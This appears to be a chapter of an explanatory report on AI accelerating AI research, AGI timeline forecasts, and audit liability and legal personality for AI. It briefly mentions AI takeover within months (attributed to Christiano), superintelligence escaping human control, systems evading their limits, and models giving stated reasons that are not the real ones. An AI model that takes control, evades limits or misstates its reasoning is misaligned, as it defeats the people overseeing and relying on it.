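*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes, or expects, its models improving as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic would also meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

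In a securities filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in a second amendment that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

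There is good reason to let expectations count, because a safety rule that required clear evidence of acceleration could come into force too late. Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The forecast appears in a securities filing, where false statements can bring legal penalties. That is some reason to take it seriously, though investors may also like the prospect of faster progress.

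Anthropic may have come close to the threshold several months earlier. In August, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". Reasonable methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

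### How much faster the researchers must be working

To double the pace of AI progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026) works through this reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its Anthropic assessment or see the redacted parts.

If computing power for training grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra puts the factor at two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments also grows no faster than before, research labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the speed-up needed by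 now may be about ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every actual day.

Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, approached the question from the other side in July, by estimating the speed-up from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. But code is only part of research. If it took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the researcher's total speed-up at

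$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The actual figure could be lower, because AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. In an earlier METR trial, programmers who could use AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a given task. Correcting for this brings Kwa's estimate down to about two. The actual figure could also be higher, because AI helps with more than writing code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

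A third set of estimates comes from asking staff. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models, according to Cotra. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people using AI tools reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in speed. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be just as bad at judging their own speed.

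A true speed-up of three to ten times would fit METR's finding reasonably well. But even if researchers were working ten times faster, they could be near the limit of what faster work alone can achieve.

### Thorstad's objections to a singularity

Philosophers were debating such limits before anyone had measured an acceleration. The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. David Thorstad (2024) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that supporters of the hypothesis had not justified the growth it requires. Accelerating growth seldom lasts, so he thinks the claim that AI will be an exception needs strong evidence. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

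One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites economists who studied computer chips, whose density has doubled about every two years for decades. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

In the model above, whether recursive improvement would slow down depends on whether *b* is greater than *a*, and Thorstad's evidence shows only that *b* is greater than zero. Chip density doubled about twenty times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before, which makes *b* about 0.2. If each doubling of density had also doubled the amount of research, progress would have accelerated sharply. Economists have found that ideas get harder to find much faster in many other fields, and nobody knows which case AI will resemble.

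His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Suppose that AI makes 90% of research work a hundred times faster, but people still have to do the other 10% at the old speed. Research as a whole then becomes only about nine times faster:

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/100} \approx 9.2$$

Even infinitely fast AI would only raise this to ten. Supporters of fast growth can reply that AI will eventually do the remaining 10% as well. They may be right, but any further speedup would then depend on automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest. In Epoch AI's tests, current models struggled to design informative experiments and to detect when their own work was poor.

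Thorstad also argues that physical limits will eventually stop growth, and that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Those limits may be far above human ability, so the slow growth of intelligence is a more serious problem for a fast path to super AI. If doubling an AI system's resources makes it only slightly better at research, *a* may be well below 1, and growth can slow even if ideas get harder to find only gradually.

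Genewein and colleagues discuss more specific obstacles. Developers may run out of high-quality data, though models could generate more training data by acting in simulations and the real world. More advanced systems may need far more computing power, and companies may have to divide their chips between research and paying customers. Current methods may also reach their limits by the end of the decade.

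### Whether fast researchers can make up for scarce chips

Computing power is the most important possible bottleneck because researchers need it to test their ideas. An AI might think of a thousand improvements to a training method in an afternoon, but if each test occupies thousands of chips for a week, most of the ideas will have to wait.

Kwa and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, both use a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

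$$R = L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

*R* is the output of research, *L* is research labour by people and AI together, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. With *C* fixed, research labour has to become about 3.5 times faster to double output.

The formula assumes a value for what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how well labour can substitute for computing power. Two things that are useful only together, like left and right shoes, have a σ near zero, while things that easily replace each other, like butter and margarine, have a high σ. Greenblatt's formula sets σ to 1. The results below use his weights and hold computing power fixed, but vary σ.

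| How well labour replaces computing power | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Badly (σ = 0.5) | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1, Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 times | 45 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 320 times |

In the first row, a lab whose researchers became ten times faster would double its output, but making them faster still would add almost nothing. In the last row, most of the gains would still be ahead. A doubling of research output could therefore mean either that the pace of research is near its limit or that a long acceleration lies ahead.

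Estimates of σ are inconclusive because they depend on how the size of experiments is modelled. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Labour could replace computing power fairly easily in one version of their model, but not in a second version that allowed for experiments growing as the largest models grow. The second version seems more realistic if ideas have to be tried in large models before anyone can trust them, and the first if small tests are usually good enough.

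A compute bottleneck can also reverse the growth model's result. With a fixed number of chips, Greenblatt's formula reduces *a* from 1 to 0.55. If *b* is 0.7, each doubling then takes about 11% longer than the last, rather than 19% less time as it would without the chip constraint.

More efficient algorithms could offset some of this by letting a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Labs are also buying more chips, and Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling each year. Under Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies research output by about 1.6 each year even if researchers get no faster. A lab with eight times the computing power and researchers working 3.5 times faster would have about five times the research output. But growth that depends on new chips is limited by how fast factories can make them and power companies can supply electricity.

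Extra chips for research are another reason to be cautious about METR's 80% figure. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers speed up, it has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing power doubles research output, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Once Tadepalli accounts for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This is consistent with METR's finding that faster growth in *training* compute cannot explain the change, because computing power for experiments is a separate input. But Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from an incentive, and Anthropic may not have been able to get as many chips as it wanted.

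The dispute matters for policy as well as forecasting. If AI labour causes most of the acceleration, limiting how labs use AI in research would slow it. If computing power for experiments causes much of it, as Tadepalli thinks, regulators could limit computing power instead.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

METR's finding is strong evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research in at least one leading company. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it would now be surprising if there were none. Critics can no longer fairly say that people who expect superintelligence soon are relying on a purely theoretical feedback loop.

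Doubling the pace of progress would cut the time left until superintelligence from ten years to five, or from sixty to thirty, but it does not show how much time was left to begin with. No score on the benchmark index marks the start of superintelligence, and the index measures well-specified tasks, which models already do best. The pace could double on those tasks and rise much less on the judgement and reliability that current systems lack. Effects on the wider economy could take longer still, because other organisations have to adopt what the labs build.

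A single doubling of pace also doesn't show that the acceleration is compounding. AI could instead keep improving steadily at the new pace. In the growth model, whenever *a* is larger than *b*, the pace keeps doubling, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took the year ending in October 2026, the pace would reach four times the old one around April 2027 and eight times around July. All the remaining doublings would happen before October 2027. Cotra points out that this kind of naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

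That prediction is unusually easy to test if Anthropic keeps sharing its data. If METR repeated its assessment in the summer of 2027 and found a pace at least four times the old one, the case for a short path would become much stronger. If the pace were still about double, AI would be helping to build better AI without causing an intelligence explosion.

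## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will outperform top professionals at nearly everything, partly because they are answering different questions. One group sees a roughly even chance of this happening before 2028, while the median expert on a large panel puts a similar milestone at 2050.

### A panel's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. A 2025 survey about AI in science was answered by 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year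 of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that experts and superforecasters submitted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The main question used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

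This standard is much higher than DeepMind's for AGI but lower than the one for superintelligence. The word "every" makes it especially hard to meet. A system that outperformed nine in ten auditors, lawyers and programmers would still fail if it could not also outperform nine in ten air traffic controllers.

The panel's date of 2050 assumes that the milestone comes before 2100. The institute first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. It then asked when the milestone would come if it did come this century, and the median expert said 2050 while the median superforecaster said 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives a rough overall forecast.

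| By the year | Chance if it happens this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

Strictly speaking, the experts were predicting when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. People may take years to agree, as the September 2026 arguments over whether AGI had arrived suggest. An earlier question to the panel caused a related problem because it asked what panelists would say rather than how likely the event was. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

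The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and before METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Even in May, AI was advancing faster than many panelists expected. METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The median expert expected the best model to succeed 80% of the time on 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the institute repeated the AGI question now, it would probably get earlier dates, though nobody knows how much earlier.

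Another of the panel's answers does not fit easily with its 2050 forecast for AGI. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, including an 11% chance of an impact like the rise of humans. The 35% figure is well above the 20% chance they gave for AGI by 2039. Either they think AI can transform the world without meeting the definition of AGI, or their answers are not entirely consistent.

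### Anthropic's staff and the American public

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults many of the same questions. They surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

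Those figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them might answer yes. A Nobel-level discovery also requires far less than superintelligence, since one great result in one field would be enough. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is arguably already an achievement of that size, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

People's answers about their own jobs better indicate how broad they expect AI's abilities to be. More than half of the Anthropic staff thought that by 2030, AI could do at least four fifths of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. Some of the gap must come from differences in their jobs, because Anthropic employs many programmers and researchers, while the public includes nurses and roofers. The staff could also be better informed because they see unreleased models, and too hopeful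 because they profit if AI succeeds.

The two groups reason similarly about the economy. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups disagree mainly about how capable AI will be. When the researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for American growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Even the public's figure is more than twice the normal rate, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that change will be slow.

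### The "AI 2027" forecasters

The *AI 2027* team forecasts when AI will reach several milestones on the way to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. The last milestone before superintelligence is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

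In August 2026, they explained a simple way to date the automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If AI now makes programmers *u* times as fast, the gain is *u* − 1. Suppose that this gain doubles every *d* months and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of *U*. The wait in months is then

$$t = d \,\log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.2, the wait would be 33 months. The arrival date also depends on the doubling time, which the forecasters based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and such self-reports are unreliable.

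In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as METR's figures implied. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028.

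Lifland's date moved about three years earlier in seven months, even though it is now for a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone than the coder he had dated to 2030. He and his colleagues reacted sensibly to surprising evidence, but a forecast that moved this far could also move back. They checked the new date with several methods, most of which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these methods use the same METR estimate or the reports of Anthropic's own staff, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be.

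*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks when a group of public forecasters expect AGI. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next month should choose it now, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that people react slowly to evidence or follow one another.

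The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though Lifland and colleagues want companies and governments to do so. If that happens, 2027 could pass without a superhuman researcher, and the forecast would not have been wrong.

### Traders and AI researchers

On Kalshi, a prediction market, people bet on when OpenAI will reach AGI. In spring 2026, prices implied a chance of about 31% before 2028 and 45% before 2030, according to Longterm Wiki. Traders had traded only $571,000 on the question, which doesn't cover other companies that might reach AGI first.

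A much larger group of AI researchers has answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date 69 years later, to 2116. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

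The survey's combined forecast also depends on how analysts calculate it. Each researcher gave only three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The survey is also three years old, and it is better evidence of how unreliable distant dates are than of what researchers think now.

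### Different questions and a real disagreement

| Forecasters | What they are dating | When they answered | Median, or the nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI succeeds on 80% of software tasks that take a person 8 hours | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | the same | April–May 2026 | 2028 |
| LEAP experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens this century |
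| LEAP superforecasters | the same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Anthropic staff | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | August 2026 | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| American adults | the same | August 2026 | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| "AI 2027" forecasters | AI replaces a company's human researchers | November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| "AI 2027" forecasters | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
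| Kalshi traders | OpenAI reaches AGI | spring 2026 | 45% chance before 2030 |
| AI researchers | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI researchers | machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2023 | 2116 |

Many of these forecasts are compatible. Someone could expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2028, complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and beat top professionals in every office job by 2050. None of the medians is for superintelligence as Bostrom or DeepMind define it, which is harder to achieve than anything in the table.

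The definitions cannot explain the gap between the LEAP experts and the "AI 2027" forecasters, though. The "AI 2027" forecasters give AI about an even chance of matching top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The LEAP experts give it only about a 20% chance of beating the 90th percentile by 2039, though that milestone is no harder. The LEAP experts answered before METR's report and had to allow for slowdowns, high running costs and the time people take to agree. Those differences might explain several years of the gap, but probably not two decades.

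Forecasters still disagree about what happens after AI becomes very good at software. The median LEAP expert expects a gap of 20 years between AI that can do eight-hour programming tasks and AI that can do every office job. The "AI 2027" forecasters think automated AI researchers will develop the remaining abilities within months or a few years, because their progress will speed up their own research. METR found that AI already accelerates research, which suggests that 20 years is too long. But Epoch AI found in November that the models have trouble judging their own work, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will be able to do the remaining jobs within months.

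### Three in ten audits by 2025

For *Deep Shift* (2015), the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information and communications technology when each of 21 "tipping points" would happen, and received 816 responses. One tipping point was AI performing 30% of corporate audits, which three quarters of respondents expected within ten years. The average expected date was 2025, excluding respondents who answered "never". Audit researchers have cited this survey result as the report's own projection that AI would perform 30% of corporate audits by 2025.

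The forum didn't define "performed by AI", so the result depends on how the phrase is read. The forecast failed completely if it meant that AI does the audit. Human partners still sign the opinions and human teams gather most of the evidence, and EY began its worldwide rollout of AI agents only in 2026. If using some AI is enough, the forecast was probably too cautious. *The Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence in Auditing* (Munoko, Brown-Liburd and Vasarhelyi, 2020) notes that all of the Big Four firms, which audit most large listed companies, already reported using AI in areas such as risk assessment and tests of transactions.

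The literal reading is the natural one, since the forum listed the audit milestone under white-collar jobs and wrote of AI replacing work that people do. On that reading, the respondents were far too optimistic, even though they worked in technology. They made the same mistake elsewhere in the survey, where 78% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads by 2025, and 91% expected a tenth of people to be wearing clothes connected to the internet.

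### A famous proof, eleven years early

The LEAP panel, by contrast, underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The experts' median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Linear interpolation between the last two gives a 50% chance by around 2037. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

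One forecast can't show that the panel is badly calibrated, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The experts also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them had given at least even odds by 2030. Some of the low answers reflected the prize's rules rather than the mathematics. The prize can't be awarded until at least two years after publication, so nobody could collect it for the Riemann hypothesis before late 2028, and several forecasters thought this made the early dates nearly impossible.

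The reasons other sceptics gave have proved less accurate. LEAP quotes an expert who thought current AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Several experts pointed out that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). These experts described the models' weaknesses in 2025 fairly well but expected those weaknesses to last much longer than they did.

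### Who has come closest

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted would happen in six months typically took between six and eighteen. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also proved too slow, although critics at the time had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

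That counts only modestly in the executives' favour. They tend to predict fast progress whatever the evidence, so their forecasts look accurate when progress is fast. Eighteen months is also a short period over which to test people who are now forecasting something that has never happened.

Measurable progress has also been a little slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that it was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. At that pace, the progress expected in 18 months takes 24. However, the METR report has since estimated that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, so the scenario may have been too slow on the measure that matters most for recursive improvement.

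Forecasts of superintelligence itself go back much further. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In 1998, Bostrom made a case that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of this century. The periods that Vinge and Bostrom gave have not yet ended.

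The record of earlier forecasts suggests treating predictions about what AI can do differently from predictions about how it will be used. Over the last two years, most forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do, while the technologists of 2015 badly overestimated how soon organisations would hand over whole jobs to it. A few cases cannot prove a general rule, but these fit the evidence that audit firms and other organisations take years to change. The underestimates are more relevant to superintelligence, because it is a matter of ability.

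### Whether "imminent" is the right word

The LEAP date of 2050 is therefore probably too late, and the "AI 2027" forecast deserves to be taken seriously. But it depends heavily on one assessment of one company, whose most important evidence outsiders cannot read, and it assumes nobody slows down.

Suppose a reader takes 50% as the "AI 2027" group's chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, and assumes that the LEAP experts would give it 2%. Trusting both groups equally leads to a chance of

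$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 26\%$$

Giving the "AI 2027" group only a fifth of the weight lowers the chance to about 12%. Both figures are high for an event that would change so much, but they mean that it probably won't happen by then, and superintelligence is even less likely.

Together, the forecasts support a range from about 2028 to the 2060s for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly everything, with a substantial chance that it comes within ten years. Only the start of that range is "imminent". Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, so some serious researchers do give imminent dates. Most forecasters in these surveys give later ones, and those who give imminent dates are describing what could happen if nobody slows AI down.

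## Whether audit rules should assume super AI

AI that outperforms top professionals might arrive in 2028 or in the 2060s, so the people who write audit rules have to decide how much to prepare for it now. *Artificial intelligence legal personality and accountability* (Staszkiewicz, Horobiowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a special legal status for AI, partly because nobody knows what general AI and super AI will be like.

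A legal person can hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies are legal persons, which is why a company can own a building or owe damages. An AI system with that status could in principle answer for its own mistakes in an audit, but at present a human has to answer for them.

### Who answers for an audit today

The main international rule is International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised). Its full text appears in AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021), the version the Philippines adopted. The audit firm appoints an engagement partner, an individual who is responsible for the audit and the report. The partner can assign tasks to others but remains "ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting the standard's requirements.

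The standard defines the audit team as partners, staff and other individuals who carry out audit procedures. It classes software as a "technological resource", so an AI agent that tests a thousand invoices falls in the same category as a spreadsheet. The standard also warns of automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output even when other information casts doubt on it.

EU law is more explicit that the auditor must be human. The 2006 Audit Directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2004)177* (2006), defines a statutory auditor as a "natural person" approved by a member state. The March 2026 text on EUR-Lex (2026) allows an audit firm to be a company or another kind of entity, but the statutory auditors who carry out the firm's audit must still sign the report. Making an AI system a legal person would therefore not let it sign. At most, the system might apply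 to become an audit firm, and a human would still have to sign its reports.

In the United States, the audit firm issues the report, and PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires the report to state that the firm is registered with the PCAOB. PCAOB's *AS 2101* makes the engagement partner "responsible for the engagement and its performance". The regulator originally wanted partners to sign reports by hand, as chief executives do with financial statements, but audit firms protested, according to Compliance Week. CAQ's *Form AP, Auditor Reporting of Certain Audit Participants* (2016) explains that firms must instead name the partner on a separate form for each report.

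### Forty-one interviews in Poland

Staszkiewicz and colleagues wanted to know whether legal scholars' arguments about AI personality matter to people who might use AI at work. They chose auditors over lawyers because legal training might bias the answers. Between August 2021 and August 2022, they held structured interviews with 41 people in Poland, 29 of whom listed auditing among their roles. Most of the others were researchers or worked in business.

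The team first chose participants at random but found that auditors lacked experience with AI, so it asked participants to recommend colleagues who had some. The interviewers began by asking whether auditors should consider AI when assessing the risks of an audit. They asked about legal personality later so that the question would not influence the earlier answers.

The researchers then compared the answers with about thirty arguments from the legal literature. One of these, the "problem of many hands", is that so many people help to build an AI system that nobody can prove whose fault an error was. The participants mentioned arguments 107 times, and about 85% of these matched the list. The researchers sorted the other 16 into eight new categories.

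One new category is the "cyborg paradox", which arises because a human being is a legal person and a machine is not. Suppose someone gets an artificial arm, then an implant that improves memory, then one that makes some decisions. At what point does this person lose their legal personality? Staszkiewicz and colleagues think existing law has no answer, and that lawmakers should therefore quickly rebuild the institution of legal personality.

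The paradox is weaker than it sounds. People with pacemakers and artificial limbs keep all their rights, because the law grants personality to human beings however much of the body is original. An auditor with a memory implant could therefore still sign a report, which the software on the auditor's laptop could not do. Even if some case in between were hard to classify, that would not show that humans and software are alike.

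A more practical concern is "reasoning replicability", which means whether a person can retrace how an AI system reached its conclusion. One participant, a researcher, said that the more complex a model was, the harder it would be to replicate its work to check it.

However, an auditor can replicate a result without understanding it. A saved anomaly detector can give the same scores when run twice on the same ledger, yet the auditor may not know why an entry scored high. A language model's stated reason may not be the real one, and it may change on a second run. Records of the data, settings and tool version help auditors replicate a result but don't necessarily help them understand it.

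The other new categories include the cost of hiring people who can supervise AI, and doubts about whether an auditor could argue with an AI system and change its conclusion. Another is "substitution", which means checking the result in a different way. One auditor suggested that if an investment firm lets algorithms trade shares, an auditor can check the portfolio's contents regardless of who or what chose them. This is a sensible approach that would work however intelligent the algorithm was.

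### What the interviews can support

The study is useful for finding concerns that legal scholars had overlooked, but it cannot show how common those concerns are. The eight categories rest on 16 mentions in total. The only quotation given for the cyborg paradox is about AI's legal and operational risks and does not mention cyborgs. The researchers matched each answer to the argument with the closest meaning, so the 85% figure also depends on their judgement. They accept that their synthesis is subjective and that lawyers, judges and policymakers in other countries may disagree.

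The last interview took place about three months before the release of ChatGPT. One participant's example of impressive AI was IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* more than a decade earlier. People who have since worked with language models might be more confident about using AI or more worried about it.

Opinions about audit software are not evidence of when superintelligence will arrive or what it will be like. Staszkiewicz and colleagues take the three levels of AI from Bostrom and from Kaplan and Haenlein, and list uncertainty about when general AI will arrive among the arguments in the debate. They also conclude that delaying legal recognition of AI slows the development of auditing. Their interviews did not measure this effect, and firms have since introduced AI agents on a large scale without that recognition.

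### A defendant with no money

Staszkiewicz and colleagues outline what a law should contain, without drafting one. It should include a compulsory human representative for each AI system, a fixed list of rights and duties, limits in space and time, and joint liability for the AI, its operators and the people who benefit from it. The "ultimate beneficiary" would be mainly responsible for the system. In an audit, that could be the firm that saves staff hours, the client that pays a lower fee or the investors who rely on the accounts, so a law would have to specify which.

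Supporters of legal personality for AI argue that as systems make more of their own decisions, it gets harder to trace a mistake to any human. They also argue that very heavy liability might drive programmers to work in secret. Opponents reply that legal personality would let the people behind an AI system escape the consequences of its decisions. Joint liability is meant to answer both sides by holding the AI and the humans responsible together.

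Suppose an AI tool overlooks a clause in a contract, the audited accounts are wrong as a result, and investors lose £10 million. If the law lets investors claim the whole sum from either party and the AI owns nothing, the audit firm pays £10 million, as it would if the AI had no legal status. If the law splits the loss equally, the firm pays £5 million and the investors never recover the rest. Lawmakers could require the AI to carry insurance, but the firm or the software company would have to pay for it, and requiring the firm to insure itself would give investors the same protection.

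Punishing an AI would be no easier, because a court cannot imprison software and a fine would do little to deter a system that does not care about money. Staszkiewicz and colleagues leave how to impose duties on AI to later research. They also think that people may be unable to control a superintelligence, in which case a court order would not control it either. The proposed status would be least useful for superintelligence, which is the strongest reason for wanting it.

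Lawmakers have mostly moved away from the idea of giving AI legal personality. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested studying an "electronic persons" status for the most advanced robots, but in 2020 it said AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting it. Responsibility therefore still falls on the people and companies that make and use AI.

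The rules on liability have changed more. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help an investor who relied on a bad audit. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Investors who lose money because of an AI tool's mistake therefore have to rely mainly on ordinary auditor liability law, which varies by country.

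### Which proposals need superintelligence

Much of what Staszkiewicz and colleagues want would make sense even if AI never improved again.

| Proposal | Whether it depends on superintelligence |
|---|---|
| AI must give reasons that people can follow | No; auditors already use tools whose reasoning is hard to follow |
| A human must represent each AI system | No; the engagement partner already answers for the tools used in an audit |
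| Operators and beneficiaries share liability | No; a simple program can cause a large loss |
| The AI itself is liable | The case for it assumes AI so independent that nobody can trace its acts to a person |
| AI has its own list of rights | It depends on whether AI has interests to protect, which great ability alone would not prove |
| The law limits where and for how long AI can run | Partly; firms can limit today's agents, but a system able to evade its limits would need much stronger controls |

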